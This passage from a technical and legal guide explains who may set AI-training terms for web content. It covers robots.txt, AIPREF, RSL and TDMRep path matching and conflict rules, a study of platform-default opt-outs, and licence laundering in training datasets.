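| Texts in a hosted shop | whoever owns each text, often the shop or a manufacturer | the same owner | supplier contracts, and a record of who chose the robots.txt setting |

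In the United States and Britain, an employer normally owns what its staff write as part of their job. In Germany, the reporter remains the author, and the newspaper gets its rights through the employment contract. A developer that licenses German reporting should check whether that contract covers AI training, especially if the contract is old.

Freelance contracts vary more. Under US law, without a written transfer of rights, a publisher gets little more than the right to run a freelancer's article in the publication it was written for. In *New York Times v Tasini* (2001), the Supreme Court held that publishers had infringed freelancers' copyright by putting their printed articles into electronic databases, where readers retrieved each article on its own. A training corpus also separates articles from the issue they appeared in, so a publisher can hardly infer a training right from an ordinary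 commission.

Other authors sign away all their rights. Open Access Australasia, which promotes free access to research, warns academics that a publisher may license their work to AI developers without asking them. It recommends rights retention, in which authors keep enough rights to release their own version on open terms. So a byline doesn't show who can license a piece.

With agency material, the rights may pass through several contracts, for example from a photographer to a picture agency and from the agency to news.example. *Twelve Points to Make Open Access Licensing Work* (2013), by STM, a trade association of academic publishers, states the rule that nobody can transfer more rights than they have. If the agency allowed news.example only to publish its material, news.example has no training rights to sell.

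Reserving rights is easier because one party can do it for another. Lawenda (2026) reports in *Who sets the consent signal?* that the Hamburg court in the LAION appeal treated the picture agency's reservation as the photographer's own. A publisher deals with the photographer through the agency, so it should get the agency's authority in writing.

Who may set terms for readers' posts depends on the terms those readers accepted when they joined. Some sites use those terms to put posts under an open licence. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes two examples. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, allows anyone to redistribute posts under a Creative Commons licence that requires credit and the same terms for adaptations. On GitHub, where programmers share code, comments inherit the licence of the project they are about. Other forums take only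 a non-exclusive licence to store and show posts. If news.example had only that licence, it could not sell training rights to the posts in `/forum/`. Because sites revise their terms, a developer needs the version that applied on the day of the post.

A page with a clear owner can still contain material that the owner has no right to license. A reporter may lawfully quote a few lines of a novel, but the reporter's publisher cannot license those lines to somebody else. Public-domain works can also contain protected passages, and Kandpal and colleagues mention US government publications that quote books still in copyright. An embedded video is usually on another company's server, where the publisher's robots.txt does not apply.

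A developer can ask the publisher for its standard staff and freelance contracts and a list of the addresses those contracts do not cover, because no developer will read a contract for each of the 600 pages under `/articles/`. It can also ask for an indemnity, a promise to pay if a third party turns out to own some of the pages.

### RSL's legal declarations

Really Simple Licensing (RSL), an XML format for licence terms that apply to web paths or files, has fields for some information about who may set those terms. The RSL Technical Steering Committee's *Really Simple Licensing (RSL) 1.0 Specification* (2025) defines a publisher as the "owner or controller" of digital assets, so owners and controllers use the same format. Keller objects that RSL conflates copyright with the technical control of site operators, who often own no rights in the content.

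A publisher can clarify its position in an optional part of the licence, the `legal` element:

- `warranty` contains promises about the content. The publisher can promise that it owns the rights, that it has authority to grant the licence, that to its knowledge the content infringes nobody's rights, that it has the necessary consents for personal data, and that the files contain no malicious code.
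- `attestation` is either true or false, and false unless the publisher changes it. "True" affirms that the party owns, administers or may assert the rights and has the documents on file.
- `contact` gives an address for questions, verification requests and disputes.
- `proof` links to evidence that others can check cryptographically, such as an entry in a rights registry's log.

For `/articles/`, news.example might write:

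```xml
<legal type="warranty">ownership authority</legal>
<legal type="attestation">true</legal>
<legal type="contact">mailto:rights@news.example</legal>
```

RSL's separate `copyright` element names the owner, so a licence for a wire report could name the agency. RSL also lets a publisher put a licence in the HTML around a single syndicated article, identifying the article by its address at the syndicator. The agency's ban on AI use could then appear beside the agency's text, if the publisher's software inserts it.

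None of this proves ownership. A pirate site that copied all of news.example could publish the same three lines with its own email address. RSL also does not require crawlers to check these lines. The steps it prescribes for crawlers cover permitted and prohibited uses, payment and reporting, but not the legal declarations.

An unverified declaration is still useful because it identifies someone to ask, and the words "on file" give the developer a reason to request the documents. If the declaration is false, the developer may have a claim against whoever made it, but the same element can contain disclaimers that weaken that claim. The specification's example includes a warranty of ownership alongside the disclaimers `as-is` and `no-liability`. A developer that relied on such a licence and later had to pay the true owner might recover nothing.

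The `proof` field is only as reliable as the checks behind it. If a registry examined contracts before it made an entry, the entry is useful evidence. A blockchain record on its own shows that someone made a claim at a certain time, but the claim may be false.

Shared licences make the problem larger. Under RSL, a developer that accepts a shared licence gains access to all the content whose RSL files refer to that licence. In an example that RSL publishes, a site puts everything from its root path down under the paid licence of the RSL Collective, which licenses content for many sites. One agreement could therefore cover thousands of sites whose operators each decided for themselves what they owned. Before signing, a developer should ask how the collective checks its members' rights to the content.

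### Opt-outs that a platform wrote

Many site operators did not write their own robots.txt. A company that hosts online shops usually generates the file for all of them but owns neither the shops nor their product texts. Lawenda, of the Poznan Supercomputing and Networking Center, measured how often opt-outs from AI training come from such companies.

Lawenda took every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain in Common Crawl's July to September 2026 crawls, and added older crawls and linked sites for Poland. In October a crawler tried them all and reached 3,445,751 sites. It collected each site's robots.txt, home page and a few files at fixed locations.

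A site counted as opting out if its robots.txt barred a named AI crawler from the whole site, or if it used another recognised signal against training. Most of the other signals were Content Signals, a robots.txt line from the network company Cloudflare with separate values for search, AI input and AI training. A site did not count as opting out just for closing one section to AI crawlers, as news.example might do with `/wire/`, so the results leave out refusals by path.

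Only 45,837 sites, or about 1.3%, opted out, with rates ranging from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Lawenda compared the robots.txt files with the templates of known vendors and looked for files that were identical on several sites to find out who had set each signal. Vendor defaults accounted for 78% of Czech opt-outs and 71% of Slovak ones, but only 15% to 20% in the other three countries.

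Shoptet, a company that hosts online shops, accounts for most of the Czech and Slovak opt-outs. It preselects a line that allows search but not AI training. Excluding the largest single source of opt-outs in each country would lower the Czech rate from 3.82% to 0.84% and the Slovak rate from 2.94% to 0.88%. Statistically, platforms account for 90% of the difference between the Czech and German rates.

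The design of the setting mattered enormously:

| Vendor | Setting | Share of its sites with the opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell, Polish shops | on by default | 95.2% |
| Shoptet, Czech, Slovak and Hungarian shops | on by default | 60.3% to 67.0% |
| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | owner switches it on | 0.32% to 2.09% |
| Squarespace | owner switches it on | 0.19% |

Files written for a single site made up 42% to 58% of opt-outs in Poland, Hungary and Germany. Of these individual files, 43% looked machine-generated, so the owners did not write all of them themselves. Popular sites opted out far more often than the rest. Of the 131 German sites among the world's 10,000 most popular, 31.3% opted out.

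The list of sites came from Common Crawl and underrepresented sites that opt out. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so it rarely records sites that block its crawler, CCBot, and blocking CCBot is one way to opt out. Lawenda tested the effect in Slovakia, whose registry publishes all 493,505 registered domains. In a random sample of 10,000 domains, 7,787 were reachable. Of those, 4.30% opted out, compared with 2.94% of sites on the Common Crawl list, so the list had missed about a third of the opt-outs.

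In the registry sample, vendor defaults also accounted for a smaller share of opt-outs than on the Slovak list (30% compared with 71%), and individual files for a larger share (47% compared with 22%). A study that starts from Common Crawl's records will therefore find too few opt-outs and attribute too large a share of them to platforms. The size of this error is known only for Slovakia, because the other four registries do not publish their lists.

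### Whose choice is a default?

A default protects shop owners who have never heard of Article 4 and would otherwise lose the chance to reserve their rights. The low uptake at Cloudflare and Squarespace suggests that few would act on their own, though some may have deliberately left the setting off because they want to appear in AI products. Shoptet's customers can change the default, and the law generally allows a business to act through others.

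A developer could answer that the directive requires an express reservation by the rights holder, and that a default does not express anyone's choice. Lawenda compared archived robots.txt files from 25 Shoptet shops and found that the line had appeared in 23 of them between mid-August and mid-September 2026. The 23 shopkeepers probably did not all make the same decision within a few weeks. Shoptet made it, and does not own the rights in the shops' texts. Often the shopkeeper does not own them either, because a manufacturer wrote the product descriptions.

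Under EU privacy law, a box that a website has already ticked does not count as consent to tracking, because the user has not done anything to agree. Shoptet's default preserves a right instead of giving one away, so the protective reading seems stronger for refusals, at least where the platform tells owners about the setting and lets them change it. Lawenda regards the legal question as open. Until a court answers it, a developer has little to gain by ignoring these lines.

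The RSL specification describes how a platform can publish one licence and have every hosted site refer to it, and its example permits training for a fee per crawl. A platform that granted this permission for all its shops by default would be licensing text it does not own, possibly without the shop owners' knowledge. A developer should see the clause in which the shop owners authorised the platform to sell such a licence before paying for it.

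Lawenda sets out three designs for platforms. A default with a notice reaches the most sites. A question during sign-up, such as the one Cloudflare has asked owners of new domains since July 2025, records a decision. Leaving the setting off respects the owner's autonomy, but most owners then never decide. The sign-up question is the best design for a developer or court that wants to know whose choice a signal was, because the platform can keep the answer and its date.

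Software makers differ in how they handle content signals in robots.txt. Maho's *AI Crawlers & llms.txt* explains that the company's shop software has added them to every store's file since version 26.9, with no action by the owner. *Feature request*, a post on Shopify's developer forum, complains that merchants who want to add such a signal must replace the platform's robots.txt template and lose some of the rules that Shopify maintains. If an owner switches on Cloudflare's managed robots.txt, Cloudflare puts its own text before the site's existing file and serves the two as one. A single robots.txt can therefore have two authors, and a developer cannot tell this from the address.

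### False open licences

Suppose a blogger copies the harbour story from news.example, and the blog's footer puts everything under CC BY, a Creative Commons licence that allows any use with credit. A developer looking for openly licensed text finds the blog and takes the story. The blogger had no right to license the story, so the CC BY licence doesn't cover it. The publisher's terms for `/articles/` don't help either, because the developer never visited that path.

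Researchers call this licence laundering. Books3, the collection of pirated books in the Pile, circulated under the MIT licence, a permissive software licence. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for similar cases by tracing 232,270 chains, each from a dataset through a model to an application. At least one item had no declared licence in 62.3% of the chains. Of the chains whose dataset had no declared licence, 88.8% led to a model that declared one.

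Some of those model licences may still be accurate, since a developer can license its own work and lawyers still dispute whether the weights contain copies of the data. The study also tracks licence labels rather than the underlying rights, and it covers only popular models with declared training data. But it shows that a user can learn very little about a model's training data from a clear licence on the model. Dataset labels are often incomplete too. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt and Adams, 2026) found that 96.5% of datasets with a permissive label lacked the licence text that the licence requires.

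The Common Pile is an eight-terabyte corpus of openly licensed and public domain text. To try to screen out false licences, its compilers accepted a source only if they were confident that the copyright holder had supplied the licence information. They ignored licences on whole collections for the same reason. Large web corpora are often released under ODC-By, an open licence that covers the collection but not the individual documents.

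For web pages, Kandpal and colleagues searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for three kinds of Creative Commons marker. They then manually checked the 1,000 flagged domains with the most text and kept only 537, because they could not confirm that the licence covered all the text on the others. A marker might apply only to one photograph, for example.

Other sources needed different checks. Kandpal and colleagues describe licence laundering on YouTube as "rampant", so they chose more than 2,000 channels that consistently publish original material and transcribed 1.1 million of their videos. They also downloaded about 330,000 wikis whose metadata indicated an open licence or public domain status, then removed those that seemed to contain a lot of laundered material, such as collections of song lyrics. They admit that some false licences probably remain.

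The Dutch project GPT-NL tried to automate more of this. In *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026) used a program that records where on a page it found a licence, such as the header, the footer or a link in the text. They discarded domains without a suitable licence and kept only pages with the licence in the header or footer, because a notice there usually applies to the whole domain. Position alone is not enough, though, since in one of their examples a CC BY notice in the footer covers only the site's icons.

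Careful teams can still disagree about whether to trust the same licence label. *Common Corpus* (2025) includes YouTube Commons, a set of transcripts from about two million videos that uploaders had marked CC BY. Kandpal and colleagues excluded YouTube Commons because they could not be confident that the uploaders owned what they had licensed. The GPT-NL team translated part of it into Dutch for its own corpus, even though the team wanted no false positives among its web pages.

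## Writing and reading a scope made of URL paths

A publisher has to write its terms so that a program applies them to the right pages. Location-based terms usually identify those pages with a path pattern such as `/wire/`, which the program compares with each address character by character. One extra slash in the pattern can leave a page without terms, and usually neither the publisher nor the developer gets an error message.

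### How a crawler reads robots.txt

The formats in this section borrow most of their matching rules from robots.txt. Koster, Illyes and colleagues, in *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, set those rules out in 2022 as the standard RFC 9309. Suppose news.example publishes this file:

```
User-agent: *
Allow: /
Disallow: /wire/
Disallow: /*.pdf$

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /forum/
```

A group consists of one or more `User-agent` lines and the rules below them. A crawler that wants a page from the site goes through five steps:

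1. It fetches `/robots.txt` from the root of the host. The file covers only that combination of scheme and host, so the file at `https://news.example` has no effect on any other host.
2. It looks for a group with its own name, ignoring capitals. If several groups have that name, it merges their rules. If none does, it uses the group for `*`, and if the file has no such group either, no rules apply.
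3. It compares each pattern in the group with the address, starting at the first character of the path. A pattern matches if the crawler gets to the end of it without finding a difference, whatever comes after that in the address. Capitals matter here. A `*` stands for any run of characters, including none, and a `$` marks the end of the address.
4. If several patterns match, it follows the one with the most octets (bytes), wherever that rule stands in the file.
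5. If an `Allow` and a `Disallow` rule are equivalent, it follows `Allow`. If no pattern matches, it may fetch the page.

The table applies these steps to GPTBot and to ExampleBot, a crawler the file does not name. The numbers are pattern lengths in octets.

| Crawler | Path | Matching rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExampleBot | `/articles/storm` | `Allow: /` (1) | may fetch |
| ExampleBot | `/wire/budget` | `Allow: /` (1), `Disallow: /wire/` (6) | may not fetch |
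| ExampleBot | `/articles/budget.pdf` | `Allow: /` (1), `Disallow: /*.pdf$` (7) | may not fetch |
| ExampleBot | `/articles/budget.pdf?download=1` | `Allow: /` (1) | may fetch |
| GPTBot | `/wire/budget` | none | may fetch |

A crawler with its own group ignores the general group completely, so in the last row the publisher has opened the agency's reports to GPTBot by adding two lines about the forum. To keep them closed, the publisher has to repeat `Disallow: /wire/` in GPTBot's group. In the row above, the rule against PDF files doesn't match because `$` requires the address to end in `.pdf`, and this address ends with a query.

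A crawler's name in robots.txt may contain only letters, underscores and hyphens. The name `__usage_ai-training`, which Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have promised to honour, fits that rule, so a site can add it to an ordinary robots.txt. If the file has no group for this name, the rules for `*` don't apply to it, as they would to a crawler.

The crawler converts characters outside the basic Latin set to percent-encoded bytes before it compares paths. The 6-character path `/köln/` becomes `/k%C3%B6ln/`, which is 11 bytes long and may therefore take precedence over a rule that looks longer on the screen.

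What a crawler may fetch also depends on how the server responds to a request for robots.txt. If the server returns an error in the 400 range, such as "not found", the crawler may fetch anything on the host, so deleting the file by accident opens the site at once. If the server itself fails, with an error in the 500 range, the crawler must treat the whole site as closed. After a long failure (the standard gives 30 days as an example), it may treat the file as missing or keep using an old copy.

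A crawler may also stop reading a long file, but only after processing at least 500 kibibytes, which is roughly 8,500 rules at about 60 bytes per line. News.example could therefore list each of its 600 articles separately, but a newspaper with a million articles would need patterns.

### Programs that read the same file differently

Python's standard library includes a robots.txt parser that used to work quite differently from RFC 9309. Before the CPython change *Support RFC 9309 in robotparser*, the parser followed the first matching rule instead of the longest, did not support `*` or `$` as special characters, and treated an empty line as the end of a group. With the file above, a program using the older parser would match `Allow: /` first and fetch everything, including the agency's reports. A publisher can protect `/wire/` in both versions by listing the narrow rules before the broad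 one, because order makes no difference to a parser that follows the standard.

Wildcards cause a smaller disagreement. Under the standard, the match with the most octets applies, but the standard does not define how to count a `*`. Suppose a site allows `/wire/` and disallows `/*.pdf$`, and a crawler wants `/wire/budget.pdf`. If the crawler counts every character of the patterns, the ban on PDF files applies because its pattern has seven characters and `/wire/` has six. The source code of one parser for the Rust programming language, published on docs.rs, leaves out `*` and `$`. This reduces the ban's count to five, so the crawler fetches the file. Publishers can avoid the problem by adding `Disallow: /wire/*.pdf$`, which is longer than `/wire/` under both ways of counting.

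### Content-Usage rules in AIPREF

Robots.txt on its own controls fetching. AIPREF, the IETF working group on usage preferences, wants to add a line about how a page is used after it is fetched. *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026) defines this line, the `Content-Usage` rule. Version 05 of the draft, dated 19 August 2026, was still the latest in late November. The companion vocabulary is at version 08, from September.

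The rule is not yet a standard, and hardly anyone uses it. In October, Lumar's *AIPREF Content-Usage*, documentation from a company that scans websites for faults, listed no deployments of the rule beyond its authors' own demos. Publishers that adopt it now are preparing for crawlers that may read it in the future.

With `Content-Usage` rules for its four sections, news.example's robots.txt might look like this:

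```
License: https://news.example/rsl.xml

User-agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: /articles/ train-ai=n
Content-Usage: /wire/ train-ai=n
Content-Usage: /photos/ train-ai=n
Content-Usage: /forum/ train-ai=n
```

The `License` line belongs to RSL. In the other lines, `train-ai=n` expresses a preference against training generative models. The publisher also uses it for `/articles/`, where it wants to sell training rights, because AIPREF has no value for "yes, if you pay". This doesn't prevent a sale. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) explains that a contract permitting a use will probably apply despite a stated preference against it.

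A crawler first uses the file's `Allow` and `Disallow` rules to decide whether it may fetch a page, and then finds the preference in the `Content-Usage` rule with the longest matching path. A `Content-Usage` rule without a path covers every page that no other `Content-Usage` rule matches.

Under the draft's wording, only the longest matching rule applies to a page, so a narrower rule drops any preference it does not repeat. Suppose a site writes `Content-Usage: train-ai=n, ai-use=n` for everything, where `ai-use` concerns giving a page to a model as input, and then adds `Content-Usage: /articles/ train-ai=y`. The second rule does not mention `ai-use`, so the site has also dropped its objection to AI input for articles, probably without meaning to. To keep that objection, it has to repeat `ai-use=n` in the narrower rule.

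### Scope and discovery in RSL

An RSL licence can state what AIPREF cannot, namely that training is available for a price. News.example could publish this file at the address in its `License` line:

```xml
<rsl xmlns="https://rslstandard.org/rsl">
  <content url="/articles/">
    <license>
      <permits type="usage">ai-train</permits>
      <payment type="purchase">
        <custom>https://news.example/ai-licence</custom>
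      </payment>
    </license>
  </content>
  <content url="/wire/">
    <license><prohibits type="usage">ai-train</prohibits></license>
  </content>
  <content url="/photos/">
    <license><prohibits type="usage">ai-train</prohibits></license>
  </content>
  <content url="/forum/">
    <license><prohibits type="usage">ai-train</prohibits></license>
  </content>
</rsl>
```

Each `content` element sets terms for one scope, which the publisher writes in the `url` attribute. For a licence that crawlers find through robots.txt, the RSL Technical Steering Committee requires the scope to be a path that follows RFC 9309, which allows wildcards. The publisher therefore can't write `https://img.cdn.example/` to cover its picture files. Under RSL, a list of permitted uses is complete, so the licence for `/articles/` covers only training. The publisher would need another `license` element to permit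 search.

A crawler can find an RSL licence in five places: the `License` line in robots.txt, a header in the server's response, the HTML of a page, an RSS feed, and the metadata of a file. The specification requires the crawler to check all that are available. If it finds no valid licence, it must treat the page as unlicensed, which in RSL means only that nobody has granted permission under RSL. A copyright exception may still allow the copying.

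A `License` line above the first `User-agent` line applies to all crawlers, while one inside a group applies only to crawlers that use that group and replaces the general licence for them. If news.example later agreed special terms with OpenAI, it could put a different `License` line in GPTBot's group, and that line would apply to GPTBot instead of the one at the top of the file.

Scopes made of paths become ambiguous when many sites share a licence server, the service that sells licences automatically. The specification identifies a licence by its server and `url` value together, but hundreds of sites on one server may all use `/` as that value. The specification's sample purchase request avoids this by sending the full address, `https://example.com/`, although its instructions call for the `url` value. A developer that buys a licence this way should check that the host's name appears in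 the purchase record.

### Location patterns in TDMRep

TDMRep, a format for reserving text and data mining rights under EU law, also uses paths but chooses between them differently. Under the W3C Community Group's *TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep)* (2024), a site publishes a `tdmrep.json` file in its `/.well-known/` directory. The file lists rules, each with a `location` pattern and a `tdm-reservation` value of 1 (reserved) or 0 (not reserved). A rule can also link to a policy that explains how to get a licence.

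The May 2024 report is not a formal W3C standard, but it was still the current version in August 2026, according to Lumar's *TDMRep*. Its users include Elsevier, Springer Nature and several French newspapers.

Suppose news.example wants to reserve its whole site except for the weather reports, which anyone may mine. It could write:

```json
[
  { "location": "/articles/weather/", "tdm-reservation": 0 },
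  { "location": "/", "tdm-reservation": 1 }
]
```

The special characters work as they do in robots.txt, but the first matching rule in the file applies, however short it is. If the publisher swapped these two rules, `/` would match every address first and reserve the weather reports along with everything else. A developer that reused its robots.txt code would then wrongly treat the weather reports as free, because that code applies the longest matching rule.

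Under both RFC 9309 and TDMRep, a program should use "the most specific match", but this means the longest match in RFC 9309 and the first match in TDMRep. RSL also gives priority to more specific terms, but it has no formula for comparing them.

### Six test addresses

The table runs six addresses through the `Content-Usage` rules and the RSL file above. "Unknown" is AIPREF's result when it finds no preference.

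| Address | Comparison with `/articles/` | AIPREF | RSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| `news.example/articles/storm` | matches | no training | training for sale |
| `news.example/articles` | path ends before the final slash | unknown | unlicensed |
| `news.example/Articles/storm` | `A` differs from `a` | unknown | unlicensed |
| `news.example/articles/storm?print=1` | matches; the query makes no difference | no training | training for sale |
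| `www.news.example/articles/storm` | different host | depends on that host's robots.txt | depends on that host |
| `img.cdn.example/storm.jpg` | different host | depends on that host's robots.txt | depends on that host |

A pattern that begins with `/articles/` doesn't match `/articles`, which is probably the section's front page, so the publisher's terms wouldn't cover the list of headlines there. Shortening the pattern to `/articles` would fix this, but it would also match `/articles-from-partners/`, where the publisher may not own any of the content. Adding a rule for `/articles$` is safer because it matches only that exact address, though `/articles?page=2` then needs its own rule.

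Some servers treat `/Articles/storm` and `/articles/storm` as the same page. If the terms cover only one spelling, the full text of the story is also available at an address without terms. The site can redirect all such variants to the covered spelling, which also reduces duplicates in search engines.

Under AIPREF, news.example can replace its four rules with the single rule `Content-Usage: train-ai=n`, because it has the same preference for all four sections. This rule has no path, so it also covers the front page, the misspelled address and any section the publisher adds later. Path rules are useful only where the terms differ, and even then a general rule should cover whatever they miss.

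No rule in news.example's file can cover the last two rows. Many sites serve the same pages with and without `www`, and whether the terms apply to both depends on how the `www` host handles robots.txt. If `www.news.example/robots.txt` redirects to the main file, a crawler should follow up to five redirects and apply the rules it finds to the `www` host. If the `www` host has its own robots.txt, the publisher must copy the terms into it. If it has none, the crawler may fetch everything there and finds no terms.

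An RSL file can serve both hosts. When a page links to the file in its HTML, the crawler reads the paths in the file relative to that page's host. The pattern `/articles/` then refers to the articles on `www.news.example`, even if the file is on `news.example`.

The picture is harder to cover because, although the page about the storm may be under `/photos/`, the image file is on img.cdn.example, and a dataset such as CommonPool would list the file's address. If news.example controls that host, it can publish a robots.txt there. If the host belongs to a delivery company with thousands of customers, that company controls the robots.txt. The publisher may still be able to have the server send terms in a header with each image. Both AIPREF and RSL support such headers for images as well as pages.

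### When two terms conflict

Publishers often end up with contradictory terms, for example because the newsroom and the advertising department edit the same file. The four formats resolve such conflicts in different ways:

| Format | Opposite rules for the same path | Site forbids, page permits | No rule matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | access allowed | no page-level rules | access allowed |
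| AIPREF | training disallowed | training disallowed | unknown |
| RSL | prohibition wins | unclear | unlicensed |
| TDMRep | first rule wins | page wins | unset |

If news.example's robots.txt file contains both `Allow: /wire/` and `Disallow: /wire/`, a crawler should fetch the pages, because the robots.txt rule for ties favours access. If the file instead contains `Content-Usage: /wire/ train-ai=y` and `Content-Usage: /wire/ train-ai=n`, the crawler applies the vocabulary's rule for combining preferences, under which a single "no" is enough. Reusing the code for robots.txt ties here would turn a refusal into permission.

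AIPREF gives a different result if both values are on the same line. In `Content-Usage: /wire/ train-ai=n, train-ai=y`, only the last value counts, so the preference is to allow training. A rule for `/` and a rule with no path can look tied because they cover the same pages, but the path `/` is one byte longer, so its rule presumably wins everywhere.

In RSL, a prohibition overrides a permission for the same scope, regardless of the order of the elements. If two scopes differ, the narrower one takes precedence. In the specification's example, a site permits everything under `/` but forbids training under `/articles/`, so nobody may train on the articles.

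News.example might instead forbid training on the whole site through the licence in its robots.txt, but link from the HTML of `/articles/storm` to a second licence that permits training for a fee. Under the specification, the most specific licence, such as one for a single page, takes precedence over a broader one, so training on the article would be available for a fee. But the specification also says that if two licences conflict, a client must honour the "most restrictive combination of rights", which would forbid training on the article.

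The publisher can argue that a crawler should apply the instructions in order, and look for the most restrictive combination only if two licences are equally specific. If the most restrictive terms always applied, a page could never relax the terms of its site, and the preference for specific licences would have little effect. A cautious developer can reply that the specification also requires clients to interpret licences conservatively, so that they do not expand rights by accident. The specification's example doesn't settle the matter, because its narrower scope is also the more restrictive one.

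The publisher's argument seems better, because a publisher that offers a licence on one page presumably intends it to apply. The developer would still face the consequences if a court or the publisher disagreed, so it should ask for confirmation before training. The publisher can avoid the question by writing separate scopes that do not overlap, as in the RSL file above, instead of banning the whole site and making exceptions for individual pages.

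Even within one file, it can be unclear which of two overlapping scopes applies, because RSL also counts a narrower use as more specific. Suppose a site forbids `ai-train` under `/` and permits `ai-all`, RSL's term for every AI use, under `/articles/`. The specification has no rule for whether the permission takes precedence because its path is narrower or the prohibition does because its use is narrower, so the publisher should use the same term in both places.

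TDMRep has the clearest rule for conflicts between site-wide and page-level values. A value in the server's header replaces the one in `tdmrep.json`, and a value in the page's HTML replaces both. If the header or page contains no value, the earlier one still applies. Publishers can therefore make exceptions, but an error in one template can cancel a reservation on thousands of pages.

Under AIPREF's combining rule, the refusal takes precedence instead. If robots.txt contains `train-ai=n` for the whole site, a page cannot override it by sending `train-ai=y` in its header. The site has to make the exception in robots.txt, where the longer path takes precedence before the combining rule applies.

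### What happens to a path that is closed to crawlers

AIPREF applies usage preferences only to pages that a crawler may fetch. If news.example adds `Disallow: /wire/` to its robots.txt file, its existing line `Content-Usage: /wire/ train-ai=n` stops having any effect. In Illyes and Thomson's example, a URL under the disallowed path `/never/` has no usage preference.

This matters even though a crawler that obeys the file never gets the page, because developers can get copies from other sources. Suppose a developer finds one of the 200 wire reports in a dataset collected by someone who ignored robots.txt. The dataset includes the original address, so the developer looks it up in news.example's file. AIPREF would have returned "no training" if the path were open, but it returns nothing because the path is closed. By adding a stricter rule about fetching, the publisher has lost its stated preference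 about use. Keller and Thomson take no position on what developers should do when a preference is unknown, so some may decide to train.

If the copy comes from another site that runs the same agency's reports, news.example's file does not apply, whether the path is open or closed. The developer has to read the other site's terms.

The result can also depend on which crawler fetched the page. Suppose news.example closes `/wire/` to GPTBot but leaves it open, with `train-ai=n`, to Common Crawl's CCBot. CCBot may collect the reports, but the preference against training applies to its copies. If OpenAI looked up the same address under GPTBot's group, it would find no preference. A developer that uses an archive should therefore read the group that applied to the archive's crawler as well as its own.

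The rule has some justification, because sites close paths for many reasons, such as keeping crawlers out of endless calendar pages, so a `Disallow` line on its own is weak evidence of what a publisher thinks about training. The rule is harder to defend where the publisher has also stated its wishes in an explicit `Content-Usage` line for the closed path. Illyes and Thomson do not explain why a developer should disregard those wishes.

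An unknown preference does not make training lawful, and a court in the EU might still accept the `Disallow` line as a rights reservation. The unknown preference matters most to developers that rely only on an automated check.

News.example can leave `/wire/` open and refuse training there, but then crawlers will copy the agency's reports for other purposes. Or it can keep the path closed and have its server send `Content-Usage: train-ai=n` as a header with every page, so that anyone who fetches a report despite the ban receives the preference along with the text. The draft's limit on closed paths appears in its section on robots.txt, so the header should still apply. The agency would probably prefer this option, because it keeps out crawlers that obey robots.txt and still sends a refusal to the others.

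### Common drafting errors

Most mistakes in these files make a rule too broad or remove it without any warning. The table gives some typical ones.

| What the publisher writes | Effect | How the error shows |
|---|---|---|
| `Disallow: /wire` | also closes `/wireless-reviews/` | pages disappear from search results |
| `Disallow: wire/` | does not fit the format, so crawlers may skip it | server logs show crawlers under `/wire/` |
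| `Disallow: /wire/` above the first `User-agent` line | belongs to no group, so crawlers should ignore it | the same log entries |
| `Content-Usage: /wire/train-ai=n` | without a space, the whole value becomes the path | a lookup for `/wire/` returns "unknown" |
| `Content-Usage: Train-AI=n` | capitals make the preference unreadable | a syntax checker reports it |
| `Content-Usage: train-ai=no` | only `y` and `n` count, so the preference is unknown | a syntax checker reports nothing |
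| `"tdm-reservation": "1"` | the quotation marks make the value invalid, so nothing is reserved | a TDMRep checker reports it |
| `<prohibit>` instead of `<prohibits>` | the whole RSL file is invalid | crawlers treat all four sections as unlicensed |

Lumar explains that uppercase letters, as in `Train-AI=n`, break the syntax, but the draft expressly does not count an unfamiliar value, such as the `no` in `train-ai=no`, as an error. A publisher who relies on a checking tool can therefore get a clean report for a line that expresses no preference. The RSL mistake is the most serious, because one missing letter in the terms for `/wire/` also removes the offer to sell `/articles/`.

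A misplaced line can be just as hard to notice. Lumar's *robots.txt* warns that a directive above the first group "silently applies to nobody". RSL's `License` line is an exception, because it applies to every crawler when placed there. If it is placed at the bottom of the file, where sites often put their sitemap address, it becomes part of the last group. If that group is for GPTBot, only GPTBot has to follow the licence.

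This can happen even if the publisher never moves the line. Cloudflare's managed robots.txt adds text at the top of the file. If that text ends with a group for one crawler, a `License` line that used to open the file becomes part of that group. The publisher's own copy still looks correct. The fault appears only in the version the server sends, so anyone checking the terms needs to download the live file.

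A publisher can catch most of these errors by keeping a list of real addresses and their expected results, and running it through a parser whenever the file or the site's address structure changes. The six test addresses are a good start for news.example. The list should also include pages that no rule should match, such as `/wireless-reviews/`, because a pattern that is too broad will pass any test that contains only the pages it was meant to cover.

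## Naming the uses that the terms allow or forbid

A rule that matches the right pages must also name the use it allows or forbids. A developer could train a model on the page `/articles/storm`, test a finished model with it, let a chatbot read it before answering a question, or list it in search results. News.example's line `train-ai=n` forbids only the training.

### Four vocabularies

| Use | AIPREF (September 2026 draft) | Content Signals | RSL 1.0 | TDMRep |
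|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | `train-ai`, generative models only | `ai-train` | `ai-train` | no separate label |
| Input to a finished model | `ai-use`, unless the user supplies the content | `ai-input` | `ai-input` | no separate label |
| Storage in an AI system's index | none | none | `ai-index` | no separate label |
| Search results with links and excerpts | `search` | `search` | `search` | no separate label |
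| Every AI use | none | none | `ai-all` | no separate label |
| All automated processing | none | none | `all` | `tdm-reservation`, for all text and data mining |
| User, country and payment | none | none | yes | only in a linked policy |

RSL and Content Signals share three labels. Keller recounts that RSL's first version, in July 2025, drew on AIPREF's draft, and that RSL's editors switched to Cloudflare's terms in September. TDMRep has a single flag because it predates generative AI and was meant to cover the whole EU exception for mining.

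`train-ai` and `ai-train` look alike but have different meanings. Keller and Thomson define AI training (`train-ai`) as using a file to modify the learned parameters (the weights) of a generative model, one used to produce text, images or other synthetic content. The term excludes models used only to classify, rank or score, even if they could also generate text. RSL's `ai-train` covers the training of any AI model. Converting `ai-train=no` to `train-ai=n` would therefore drop the publisher's refusal to allow training of spam filters, without any error message.

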